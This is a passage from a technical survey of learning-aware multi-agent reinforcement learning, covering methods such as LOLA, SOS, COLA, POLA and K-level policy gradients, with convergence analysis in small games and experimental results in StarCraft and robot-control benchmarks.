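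"Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination" also tests a motorway merge, with the car in the main lane as leader. That car went first in 72% of runs under bi-level actor-critic, compared with 58% under independent Q-learning, so the order became more predictable. The driving did not become safer, as the crash rate works out at 2.6% for bi-level actor-critic and 0.5% for independent Q-learning.

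*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an opponent network, called the detective, to respond well to many different versions of agent 1. The detective simulates how agent 1 would react to each possible move, and agent 1 learns by differentiating through the detective's choices. The method aims to fix a weakness in agents that follow only a few of their opponent's learning steps. In the Coin Game, an opponent that planned by tree search earned more against agents trained with POLA, Zhao and colleagues' refinement of LOLA, than it would have by cooperating fully. Against agents trained with Best Response Shaping, its best response was full cooperation. The training also included self-play that rewards cooperation directly, so looking further ahead may not fully explain the result.

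### How far to trust the forecast

The right number of steps depends on how long the other agent will keep learning and whether it learns as predicted. One advantage of the complete response is that it doesn't depend on the opponent's step size. Willi and colleagues note that the step size LOLA assumes may differ from the real one. In the two-number example, a one-step agent that assumes a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1 goes to $x=0.2$.

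But agent 2 takes time to respond fully. If agent 1 jumps straight to $x=1$ when $y=0$, it loses 0.5 at once and remains worse off than at $x=0$ until agent 2's seventh update. If agent 2 leaves or stops learning before then, agent 1 has taken these losses for nothing.

Long forecasts do the most harm when both agents make them. In the team game where two numbers should add up to 1, with a step size of 0.1, an agent that expects one naive step from its partner corrects 12.8% of the error in each round. If it expects ten, it corrects only 0.2%, because it expects its partner to remove almost all of the error. When both agents expect ten steps, each relies on the other to make the correction, so both barely move.

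Meulemans and colleagues found a version of this problem in the iterated prisoner's dilemma that involves extortion. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate when they followed a few steps, but did badly when they followed many. The agents that followed many steps had learned to extort rather than simply to defect, since a new naive learner trained against one of their policies ended up cooperating on unfair terms. Each agent had learned to exploit a naive learner, but its actual opponent was another extortioner. When agents follow only a few steps, the predicted opponent stays close to the real one, so each agent also learns how to respond to extortion. Following many steps loses that information. Adding an ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy restored it and improved performance.

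## When do learning-aware updates converge, and to what?

With exact gradients, a learning-aware update is a fixed map from one set of parameters to the next. Whether the agents converge depends on the slopes and curvatures of their returns, and in small games one can work this out by hand. The papers on this question minimise losses instead of maximising returns, so this section uses the loss $L^i=-V^i$. They also use the same $\alpha$ for both an agent's own step size and its look-ahead rate, which is the step size it expects the other agents to use.

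### The game Hessian

Stacking the agents' own gradients gives one long vector, the simultaneous gradient. For two agents, this vector and its matrix of derivatives, the game Hessian, are

$$\xi=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_1L^1\\ \nabla_2L^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_1\nabla_1L^1&\nabla_1\nabla_2L^1\\ \nabla_2\nabla_1L^2&\nabla_2\nabla_2L^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Naive learners follow $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\xi$ and stop at a fixed point, where $\xi=0$. The diagonal blocks of $H$ contain each agent's curvature in its own parameters, and the off-diagonal blocks contain the mixed second derivatives. $H_o$ is $H$ with its diagonal blocks set to zero. $H$ would be symmetric for a single loss but usually isn't in a game, which is why agents can circle.

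Near a fixed point, a naive update multiplies the agents' displacement by $I-\alpha H$. The displacement shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of that matrix has absolute value below 1. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues of $H$ are $\pm4i$, so those of $I-\alpha H$ are $1\pm4\alpha i$, whose absolute value exceeds 1 for every positive $\alpha$. Look-ahead replaces $\xi$ with $(I-\alpha H_o)\xi$. The eigenvalues of the update matrix become $1-16\alpha^2\pm4\alpha i$, and the agents converge for any positive $\alpha$ below ¼.

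*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends the same correction for such games, because a smaller learning rate only slows the spiral.

Naive learners, which don't model their opponents, may fail to converge to an equilibrium even when it is unique. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies such learners in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It proves that they converge under a stability condition that also makes the equilibrium unique. When the equilibrium was unique but locally unstable, the learners oscillated indefinitely.

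Letcher and colleagues call a fixed point stable if $u^\top Hu\ge0$ for every direction $u$. This definition is broad enough to include the equilibrium of matching pennies, from which naive learners spiral away. They prefer stable fixed points to Nash equilibria as a target because of games like $L^1=L^2=xy$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium of this game because neither agent can gain by moving alone, but if the agents move in opposite directions, their shared loss falls without limit.

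### Why LOLA can leave a fixed point

In this notation, Letcher and colleagues write the three-term LOLA gradient as

$$(I-\alpha H_o)\,\xi-\alpha\chi,\qquad \chi_1=(\nabla_1\nabla_2L^2)\,\nabla_2L^1,$$

with $\chi_2$ defined the same way for agent 2. The part with $\xi$ contains the naive and look-ahead terms, and $-\alpha\chi$ is the shaping term.

At a fixed point the $\xi$ part is zero, but the shaping term $\chi$ need not be, because it contains $\nabla_2L^1$, the effect of agent 2's parameters on agent 1's loss. A fixed point only requires that agent 1 can't improve by changing its own parameters. A change in agent 2's parameters could still lower agent 1's loss, and then the shaping term keeps changing the parameters.

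LOLA preserves the fixed points of team games and two-agent zero-sum games. In a team game, all agents have the same loss, so $\nabla_2L^1=\nabla_2L^2$, which is zero at a fixed point. In a two-agent zero-sum game, $\nabla_2L^1=-\nabla_2L^2$, which is also zero there. LOLA can therefore fail to preserve fixed points only when the agents' interests partly conflict.

Leaving a stable fixed point can benefit the agents. In the earlier game where agent 2's number follows agent 1's, both agents gained when LOLA left the only fixed point, which is at zero.

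Setting the LOLA gradient to zero shows that, for small $\alpha$, the fixed point shifts by roughly $\alpha H^{-1}\chi$. Where the losses have little curvature, $H^{-1}$ is large, so even a weak shaping term can cause a large shift.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues built a game in which leaving the fixed points hurts everybody. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on their pedals with forces $x$ and $y$. To move together they need $x\approx-y$, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards:

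$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

Rearranging agent 1's loss gives $L^1=(x+y-1)^2+2y-1$. The squared term is the loss from the earlier team game, in which the two numbers should add up to 1. The remaining terms depend only on agent 2's number, $y$. Agent 1 can't control $y$directly, so a naive agent ignores these terms and plays the team game, while a LOLA agent tries to lower $y$.

Write $s=x+y$. Both components of $\xi$ are $2(s-1)$, so every pair of numbers with $s=1$ is a fixed point. The two losses there always sum to zero. Both components of $\chi$ are $4s$, which equals 4 at those points. Each component of the LOLA gradient is therefore

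$$2(s-1)-4\alpha(s-1)-4\alpha s=2\big[(1-4\alpha)s-(1-2\alpha)\big],$$

and it vanishes at

$$s=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the agents settle at $s=4/3$, and their total loss, $2s^2-2s$, is about 0.89 instead of 0.

Agent 2 responds to a higher $x$ by lowering $y$, which reduces agent 1's loss, so agent 1 raises $x$. Agent 2 raises $y$ for the same reason. Each agent expects the other to give way, and Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. In their 300 training runs with $\alpha=0.1$, LOLA's average loss was 4/9 per agent, which matches the predicted total of 8/9 for the two agents.

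The formula is stated for every positive $\alpha$, but LOLA reaches this resting point only if $\alpha$ is below ¼. Above that, the coefficient of $s$ changes sign and the agents move away from the resting point. Reducing their step size without changing the look-ahead rate wouldn't help, because the update would still point in the wrong direction.

The other versions of LOLA have the same problem to different degrees. With $\alpha=0.1$, they settle as follows:

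| Update | Final $x+y$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive or look-ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Original LOLA (no look-ahead term) | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Three-term Taylor LOLA | 1.33 | 0.89 |

### Fading out the shaping term

Dropping $\chi$ altogether would leave look-ahead, which keeps fixed points but mostly defects in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), by Letcher and colleagues, scales the term instead:

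$$\xi_p=(I-\alpha H_o)\,\xi-p\,\alpha\chi,\qquad 0\le p\le1.$$

This is LOLA at $p=1$ and look-ahead, with gradient $\xi_0$, at $p=0$. SOS recalculates $p$ at every update as the smaller of two limits.

One limit on $p$ prevents shaping from cancelling the look-ahead gradient $\xi_0$. If $-\alpha\chi$ points against $\xi_0$, SOS reduces $p$ until the update's component along $\xi_0$ is at least $1-a$ times the length of $\xi_0$, where $a$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At LOLA's resting point in the tandem game, $\xi_0$ and $\alpha\chi$ both equal $(0.533, 0.533)$, so they cancel. With $a=0.5$, SOS halves the shaping term, and the agents start moving back towards $s=1$.

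The other limit on $p$ phases out the shaping term near fixed points. Once the length of $\xi$ falls below a threshold $b$, SOS caps $p$ at $\|\xi\|^2$. This cap goes to zero faster than $\xi$, so the updates are essentially look-ahead as they close in on a fixed point.

Letcher and colleagues prove three results about SOS for sufficiently small $\alpha$. If SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game. If it starts close enough to a stable fixed point, it converges to that point. It also avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points where $H$ has an eigenvalue with negative real part, from almost every nearby starting point. The last two results also hold for look-ahead. The main assumptions are that the losses are smooth and that $H$ is invertible at the fixed point. The theorems cover any number of agents, provided all use the same method.

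The invertibility assumption fails surprisingly often. The tandem game itself has a line of fixed points, so its $H$ is singular and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Neural networks have the same problem whenever changing the weights leaves the policy unchanged. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pure tit-for-tat requires infinite log-odds, so no finite parameters can represent it.

The experiments are therefore important evidence. In the tandem game, SOS always reached the correct line, with an average loss of 0. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with $\alpha=1$, its policies and losses were almost identical to LOLA's. Letcher and colleagues chose a small threshold, $b=0.1$, so that SOS would not stop shaping near poor fixed points. This matters because the theorem does not distinguish good fixed points from bad ones.

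*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* also reports training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to tell it from real data, on data from several separate clusters. Naive learning kept generating data from only some of the clusters. SOS and LOLA covered them all, and look-ahead did so only very slowly. After 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution again, while SOS stayed close to it. One would expect this if LOLA's shaping term never switches off, but the paper doesn't test that explanation separately.

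SOS also has drawbacks. In the game where both agents gained from LOLA's departure from zero, two SOS agents can converge only to zero, so they lose that gain. The guarantee also no longer holds at high look-ahead rates, where Willi and colleagues found that SOS agents crashed in Chicken, as Taylor LOLA agents did.

A standard way to prove that an algorithm converges to equilibrium from every starting point is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every update until the agents reach equilibrium. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that no such argument can work for all games. It constructs games whose equilibria form a set with a hole, such as a ring. No continuous update rule can leave every point of the ring in place and also pull all other points towards it at a uniform rate, because some neighbouring points in the hole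 would have to move to opposite sides of the ring. The result covers gradient, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods. It doesn't contradict the theorems about SOS, which concern only the neighbourhood of a single point.

### Modelling each other correctly

Two LOLA agents each wrongly treat the other as naive, and earlier work had suggested this as the cause of their arrogance in the tandem game. Willi and colleagues tested the idea with consistent updates, in which each agent is right about the other's next step. Formally, the update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ must satisfy, at every parameter setting,

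$$f_1=-\alpha\nabla_1\big[L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2)\big],\qquad f_2=-\alpha\nabla_2\big[L^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2)\big].$$

Higher orders of LOLA approach such a pair only if they converge. In the tandem game, order $n+1$ corrects a fraction $k_{n+1}=2\alpha(1-k_n)^2$ of any deviation in $s$. This sequence converges only when $\alpha$ is below 3/8.

COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the sequence by training two neural networks to output $f_1$ and $f_2$. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the equations over a sample of parameter settings, and requires no derivatives above second order. In the tandem game with $\alpha=1$, the mismatch grows with each order of LOLA, but COLA's was about $3\times10^{-14}$.

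The networks were less accurate in harder games. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a look-ahead rate of $\alpha=1$, COLA's mismatch was 1.06, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA. With $\alpha=0.03$, COLA's mismatch was 0.16, worse than ordinary LOLA's 0.002. At low look-ahead rates, agents barely affect each other's updates, so the naive prediction is already good and the network's error accounts for most of COLA's mismatch.

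Consistency did not cure the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that no linear consistent pair in the tandem game keeps more than one of its fixed points, for any $\alpha$. Their formulas also show where consistent agents end up:

$$s=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8\alpha}}{2},\qquad \text{total loss}=4\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, this gives $s\approx1.17$ and a total loss of 0.40, so consistent agents do better than ordinary LOLA agents but worse than naive ones.

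A comparison with competitive gradient descent (CGD) helps identify the cause. Schäfer and Anandkumar, who introduced CGD in 2019, wrote that its series expansion recovers higher-order LOLA, but Willi and colleagues proved that it recovers higher-order look-ahead instead. In the tandem game, CGD goes to $s=1$ at any look-ahead rate. Its agents also anticipate each other's updates to unlimited depth, but they don't try to change what the others do. The resting point therefore moves because of the shaping term, not because of the wrong prediction.

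Consistent updates converge more reliably than LOLA and SOS, but they can converge to poor solutions. In the zero-sum game $L^1=xy$, $L^2=-xy$, LOLA and SOS diverge for every $\alpha$ above 1, while the linear consistent update converges at any rate, and faster at higher ones. With $\alpha=1$, each round reduces the squared distance from equilibrium to 2/9 of its previous value. In the tandem game with $\alpha=0.8$, COLA converged when LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA did not, but to a poor solution, where the formula for the total loss gives 3.2.

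The equations can also have more than one solution. With $\alpha=1$, the tandem game has two linear solutions: $f_1=f_2=-\tfrac12(s-2)$ and $f_1=f_2=-2(s+1)$. Agents that use the first reach $s=2$ in one round, while agents that use the second triple their distance from $s=-1$ every round. Repeated training runs of COLA found similar solutions, but the definition does not guarantee this.

At high look-ahead rates, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, playing a noisy version of tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also tested the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes to divide $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 and the other can reject the unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA reliably reached the fair division at a high look-ahead rate, while all the methods reached the unfair division at a low rate.

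### Measuring steps by behaviour

As the transformed prisoner's dilemma showed, LOLA's results also depend on the coordinates that describe a policy. Suppose agent 2's only parameter is its log-odds of cooperating, and we rewrite it as ten times a new parameter. The gradient with respect to the new parameter is ten times as large, and each unit of the new parameter moves the log-odds by ten. The same step size therefore changes agent 2's log-odds by 100 times as much. Agent 1's shaping term also becomes 100 times as large, even though agent 2 can still play the same policies. Changing an opponent's coordinates can amount to changing the look-ahead rate, which determines whether LOLA learns reciprocity.

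The remedy by Zhao and colleagues, POLA (proximal LOLA), starts from another way of writing a gradient step. A step of size $\lambda$ minimises a straight-line approximation of the loss plus a penalty, $\|\theta''-\theta\|^2/2\lambda$, for moving away from the current parameters. This penalty measures distance in parameters. POLA measures the change in behaviour instead, using a divergence $D$ between the old and new policies, and drops the straight-line approximation:

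$$\pi^{2\prime}(\pi^{1\prime\prime})=\arg\min_{\pi^{2\prime\prime}}\big[L^2(\pi^{1\prime\prime},\pi^{2\prime\prime})+\beta_{\text{in}}D(\pi^2\|\pi^{2\prime\prime})\big],$$

$$\pi^{1\prime}=\arg\min_{\pi^{1\prime\prime}}\big[L^1(\pi^{1\prime\prime},\pi^{2\prime}(\pi^{1\prime\prime}))+\beta_{\text{out}}D(\pi^1\|\pi^{1\prime\prime})\big].$$

Agent 1 predicts how agent 2 would respond to each candidate policy with a limited change of behaviour, and picks the policy that does best after that response. A larger $\beta$ means a smaller change. Only policies appear in the two formulas, so two sets of weights that produce the same behaviour lead to the same new behaviour. The proof requires each minimum to be unique. Taken literally, this condition fails for networks in which different weights give the same policy, but a unique best policy is enough.

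This theorem establishes invariance but doesn't guarantee convergence. POLA still shapes the opponent's learning, so it can still move away from fixed points. In the tandem game, with squared distance as the divergence and $\beta_{\text{in}}=5$ to match $\alpha=0.1$, two POLA agents rest at $s=1.24$ with a total loss of 0.60.

Exact minimisation is usually impossible, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many small gradient steps. They tested one such version, outer POLA, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies. The table shows the average probabilities of cooperating that agents had learned after 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to the usual ones:

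| Method and policy type | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table of log-odds | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, transformed table | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, table of log-odds | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
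| Outer POLA, transformed table | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

In the transformed coordinates, LOLA learned nearly the opposite of tit-for-tat. Outer POLA learned to reciprocate in all three cases, although its neural network policy was too forgiving. The remaining differences are a fair measure of how far the approximation is from full invariance.

Zhao and colleagues then used sampled gradients to train recurrent networks that remember the whole history of play. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent that always defects. LOLA agents often learned to defect throughout. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score, while LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin.

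That last result conflicts with the original finding that LOLA agents mostly collect coins of their own colour. Zhao and colleagues corrected errors in the original software, including one that always broke ties in favour of the red agent, and they describe the original results as irreproducible. They also changed the estimator, the episode length and the network, so their experiment doesn't show how much of LOLA's earlier success came from the errors. Still, it weakens the earlier evidence that LOLA works with neural networks.

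POLA is reliable but needs many more simulated episodes than LOLA. In these experiments, each full POLA update took 200 outer steps, each with three batches of 2,000 episodes, for a total of 1.2 million episodes, compared with 4,000 for a LOLA update.

### Choosing the settings

The look-ahead rate is only meaningful relative to curvature. Let $m$ be the size of the mixed second derivatives, which is 4 in matching pennies and 2 in the tandem game. With exact gradients and a single $\alpha$ for both purposes, the agents settle under these conditions:

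| Update | Matching pennies | Tandem game |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | never | $\alpha m<1$ |
| Look-ahead | $\alpha m<1$ | $\alpha m<1$ |
| Three-term LOLA | $\alpha m<0.87$ | $\alpha m<0.5$ |
| Consistent updates | always | always, with the better solution |

These limits are exact for the two games. Keeping $\alpha m$ well below ½ is a sensible starting point elsewhere, but no theorem supports it as a general rule. The product $\alpha m$ also mattered in experiments by Willi and colleagues, where higher-order LOLA stopped becoming more consistent at a look-ahead rate between 0.1 and 0.4 in the game with losses $\pm xy$, and at around 0.02 in a game with mixed derivatives ten times as large. For look-ahead and SOS, one can check a particular fixed point by testing whether every eigenvalue of $I-\alpha(I-\alpha H_o)H$ has magnitude below 1.

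Reciprocity sets a lower limit on the look-ahead rate, because agents that expect little response from each other learn to defect. Nobody has proved that there is always a rate that satisfies both the upper and lower limits. In practice, researchers try several rates and keep one that produces cooperation, which is reasonable in a simulator but harder to do with a real opponent.

Recent theory hasn't closed this gap. Reddi and colleagues proved in 2025 that repeated look-ahead converges locally if the step size is small enough, but their method lacks LOLA's shaping term. The negative result about Lyapunov functions doesn't cover LOLA either, because it applies to methods that preserve every equilibrium, and LOLA does not.

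The opponent model must correctly describe how the opponent learns as well as how it behaves. The point LOLA converges to depends on the step size it assumes for the opponent, and none of the convergence theorems allows for an error in that assumption. According to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SOS, COLA and POLA need the same information about the opponent as LOLA does, although POLA can use a fitted model of the opponent's policy.

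Zhao and colleagues gave agents models that could learn the opponent's policy from unlimited data, which removed sampling error. When the model used transformed coordinates, LOLA agents cooperated only 23% of the time after mutual cooperation, while POLA agents always did. A designer who has to infer an opponent's policy should therefore limit how much the predicted step changes behaviour, rather than how much it changes parameters. POLA's results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar for $\beta_{\text{out}}$ between 30 and 200, but were more sensitive to $\beta_{\text{in}}$ and the inner learning rate. These findings come from a few games and are not supported by a theorem.

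With sampled gradients, the eigenvalue test still describes the average motion near a fixed point if the estimates are unbiased and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. With a constant step size, the agents keep fluctuating around the point instead of converging to it. A biased estimate of the shaping term also moves LOLA's fixed point.

SOS sets the amount of shaping from the estimated length of $\xi$, which noise increases on average. If sampling error alone keeps this estimate above $b=0.1$, the limit that should switch off shaping near a fixed point never takes effect. The proof of local convergence then no longer applies, even if every gradient estimate is unbiased. Averaging $\xi$ over several batches before measuring its length would reduce this error.

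The step-size condition applies to LIIR more directly than the results about shaping do. If all agents share one reward and the intrinsic rewards are weak, $H$ is nearly symmetric, so the agents have little tendency to circle and the main danger is overshooting. To avoid overshooting near a stable fixed point, the actors' step size should be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In the team game where two numbers should add up to 1, that eigenvalue is 4, so the step size should be below ½.

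LIIR has no $\chi$, but its intrinsic reward can similarly shift the point where the actor settles. Suppose the team return is $-\tfrac12\theta^2$ and the learned reward adds $\lambda w\theta$ to the actor's objective. The actor then settles at $\theta=\lambda w$ instead of 0. The meta-gradient corrects this by shrinking $w$, so $\theta$ and $w$ converge to the team optimum, but with LIIR's published settings and plain gradient steps, $w$ would take about 28 billion updates to halve. Until $w$ has shrunk, the actor stays close to the optimum only because the weight $\lambda$ is small.

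## Does anticipating teammates' updates help cooperative teams?

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has a reason to influence the other agent's learning, because that agent would otherwise learn to defect. Teammates don't need to be influenced this way, because they all share one return $V$, and a small gradient step by any of them raises it. But simultaneous updates can still interfere with each other, for example when two agents both correct the same error.

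A shared return also simplifies LOLA's gradient. With $V^1=V^2=V$, the look-ahead and shaping terms are identical, and the three-term gradient becomes

$$\nabla_1V+2\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V)\,\nabla_2V.$$

In a cooperative team with any number of agents, differentiating through a teammate's step has the same first-order effect as doubling the anticipated step in plain look-ahead. The original LOLA, which omits the look-ahead term, is equivalent to plain look-ahead to first order in this setting. If shaping has an advantage over a longer look-ahead, it must come from higher-order effects.

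### When both agents wait for the other

Anticipation can make coordination worse. In *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation*, Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2023) studied two agents that each choose left or right and earn more if they match. Let $g$ be the reward for matching minus the reward for not matching, and let $u$ and $v$ be the two agents' probabilities of choosing left, each minus one half. The team return is then $2guv$ plus a constant.

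A naive agent 1 has the gradient $2gv$, so it moves towards the side that its teammate favours. Look-ahead adds $4\eta g^2u$, and three-term LOLA adds $8\eta g^2u$. These extra terms push agent 1 towards the side it already favours, because they account for its teammate moving towards that side too. If the agents favour different sides and the extra terms are large enough, each agent moves further towards its own side, until one always goes left and the other always goes right.

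Suppose the reward is 1 for matching and −1 for not matching, so $g=2$. Look-ahead agents can get stuck in this way if $\eta$ is above $1/(2g)=0.25$, and LOLA agents if it is above $1/(4g)=0.125$. LOLA's threshold is half as large because of the same doubling that appears in the team gradient. Naive learners that take small steps almost always end up on the same side. With a shorter anticipated step, anticipation is safe in this game and helps agents that already favour the same side commit to it sooner.

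### Repeating the look-ahead

K-level policy gradients, by Reddi and colleagues, apply look-ahead several times before the agents actually move. If $\theta_{(0)}$ holds the current parameters, level $k$ is

$$\theta^i_{(k)}=\theta^i_{(0)}+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i\big(\theta^i_{(0)},\,\theta^{-i}_{(k-1)}\big).$$

Level 1 is naive learning. At each higher level, up to a chosen level $K$, each agent responds to the updates the others would make at the level below. Every level starts from the same parameters, so the final update is a single gradient step. The agents never differentiate through one another's updates, so the method has no shaping term and doesn't need mixed second derivatives.

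The levels converge if the learning rate satisfies

$$\eta<\frac{1}{L(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $L$ limits how fast any agent's gradient can change as the others' parameters change. In the limit, each agent responds to exactly the updates that the others make. The permitted learning rate shrinks as the team grows: for the same $L$, ten agents must learn nine times more slowly than two. In the left-or-right game, $L=2g$, so the condition is $\eta<1/(2g)$, which is also where look-ahead stops being safe.

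The game in which two numbers should add up to 1 shows when the extra levels help. The table gives the share of the error that remains after one round, with a minus sign if the agents overshoot:

| Step size | Naive | Level 2 | Limit of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | −0.60 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | does not exist |

When steps are small, anticipation only slows the team down, because each agent leaves part of the correction to the other. Anticipation helps when naive agents would overshoot, but even then level 2 may not be enough. At a step size of ½, the levels alternate forever, as the orders of LOLA do.

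Convergence of the levels within one update doesn't guarantee that learning converges over many updates. To prove that it does, Reddi and colleagues add conditions on the curvature near a stationary point, which they call a local Nash equilibrium. Their theorem for a finite number of levels is too broad as written because it also covers level 1. Matching pennies meets the theorem's conditions at any learning rate below ¼, yet naive learners spiral away from that game's equilibrium. Their result for the limit of infinitely many levels doesn't have this problem.

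### K-level updates in StarCraft and robot control

To calculate level 2, an agent needs its gradient against policies that nobody has played yet. Reddi and colleagues estimate it from existing data in two ways. K-MAPPO, their version of MAPPO, multiplies the agent's own importance ratio by those of its teammates:

$$r=\frac{\pi^i(a^i\mid s)}{\pi^i_{(0)}(a^i\mid s)}\prod_{j\ne i}\frac{\pi^j_{(k)}(a^j\mid s)}{\pi^j_{(0)}(a^j\mid s)}.$$

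This product replaces the usual single ratio in PPO's clipped objective. A sample gets more weight if the teammates have become more likely to act as they did in it. The correction accounts for changes in the teammates' actions but not for changes in which states the team visits.

K-MADDPG extends MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which a centralised critic estimates the value of all agents' actions together. Instead of using ratios, it draws new teammate actions from the updated policies, gives them to the critic, and follows the critic's gradient with respect to agent $i$'s own action. This works only if the critic is accurate for the new actions, which is plausible when the updated policies are one gradient step from the old ones. Reddi and colleagues apply the same idea to FACMAC, which combines separate value estimates for each agent into a team value.

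In SMAX, a fast simulator of StarCraft-like battles, two-level MAPPO did as well as or better than every other method on 9 of 11 maps, with 10 random seeds per method. On two maps, including one with 27 marines against 30, it was the only method to win every test battle. Multiplying the ratios of 26 teammates can produce very noisy estimates, but here the algorithm made only four updates on each batch and clipped the product.

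The comparison between two-level MAPPO and ordinary MAPPO is the best evidence that look-ahead helps teams. Both used the same optimiser and training settings, and the two-level version consistently performed better.

The gains for FACMAC are larger but harder to interpret. On eight maps in StarCraft II itself, the two-level version matched or beat every other method's final success rate. It was the only method to win more than 5% of battles on two very hard maps. In four multi-agent MuJoCo tasks, where several agents control different joints of one simulated robot, it performed best overall, but on the four-legged Ant it only matched FACMAC's best performance.

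On average, the two-level version improved on FACMAC by 98% in StarCraft II and 114% in robot control. Reddi and colleagues warn that tasks on which FACMAC barely learned inflate these averages. They trained the two-level version with RMSProp and the baselines with Adam, because they found that Adam's momentum weakened the benefit of the extra level, so part of the improvement could come from the optimiser. The agents in these experiments also shared network parameters, whereas the theory gives each agent its own.

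Most of the benefit came from the second level, although in one of the tests with up to five levels, agents needed more than two to find a better policy. For FACMAC, training took 28% longer with two levels, 55% with three, 84% with four and 106% with five. Each extra level therefore adds about as much training time as the one before but usually improves the results less.

POLA, which limits how much each anticipated step changes behaviour, performed worse than two-level MAPPO on every SMAX map except one. This is weak evidence about shaping, because the POLA agents can't have used the full algorithm. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one full POLA update took 1.2 million episodes, while a SMAX run lasted 10 million steps. A run of that length would be enough for one full update only if the average battle ended within about eight steps.

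### Anticipating actions instead of parameters

A teammate's policy may have many thousands of parameters, but its action is often just a few numbers. Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this to make anticipation cheaper. Their framework, OffPA2, predicts how a teammate's action will change in a given state:

$$\Delta a^2=\hat\eta\,\nabla_{a^2}Q^2(s,a^1,a^2).$$

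Agent 1 then adjusts its action to increase $Q^1(s,a^1,a^2+\Delta a^2)$, where $Q^1$ and $Q^2$ are learned critics. Because $\Delta a^2$ depends on $a^1$, differentiating through it gives a LOLA-style update, while applying a stop-gradient to it gives look-ahead. Agent 1 does not need its teammate's parameters or a second batch of episodes, and the critics can learn from old data. The critics must be smooth enough to differentiate twice, so they use smooth activation functions instead of rectified linear units, which have no curvature.

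The shortcut assumes that a parameter step changes the action in the direction of the critic's gradient. This is true if the action is a single number, but a multidimensional action may change in another direction. The shortcut also treats the critics as independent of the agents' policies, so it ignores how agent 1's planned response in later rounds affects agent 2's current gradient. LOLA learns reciprocity through this effect.

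For self-interested agents, OffPA2 was much faster than LOLA-DiCE and scaled better. Bighashdel and colleagues compared the two in Exit-Room, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents see images of a room and choose which door to walk to. At the hardest level, LOLA with OffPA2 scored 0.93 on a scale from the lowest reward to the highest, and LOLA-DiCE scored 0.56. Anticipating one step added 24% to training time with OffPA2 and 139% with LOLA-DiCE.

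For teams, they use a hierarchy they introduced in 2023 to stop agents from waiting for each other. With two agents, the leader differentiates through the follower's predicted naive step, as a LOLA agent would, and the follower then responds to the leader's new action. In larger teams, the agents most able to influence the others go first.

In one test, a harder coordination game, two agents that can't see each other each approach one of three landmarks. They earn 2 if they meet at either green landmark and 0.4 if they meet at the grey one, but lose 20 if they go to different green ones. Only the hierarchical method consistently got both agents to the same green landmark. With the other methods, the agents often settled for the grey one, where they can't lose points.

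Bighashdel and colleagues then tried six standard tasks, two of which also included an opponent. The scores below are averages over five runs, with 0 for agents that learn separately and 1 for a fully centralised controller:

| Task | Best of three MADDPG versions | Hierarchy in a fixed random order | Hierarchy ordered by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Navigation | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
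| Physical Deception | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predator-Prey | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Walker | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Reacher | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The hierarchy performed best on all six tasks, and most of the gain remained when the order was random. The comparison somewhat favours the hierarchy, because Bighashdel and colleagues tuned the size of the anticipated step separately for each task, and ordinary MADDPG has no such setting. They also report that anticipation hurt performance at some step sizes.

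### Taking turns

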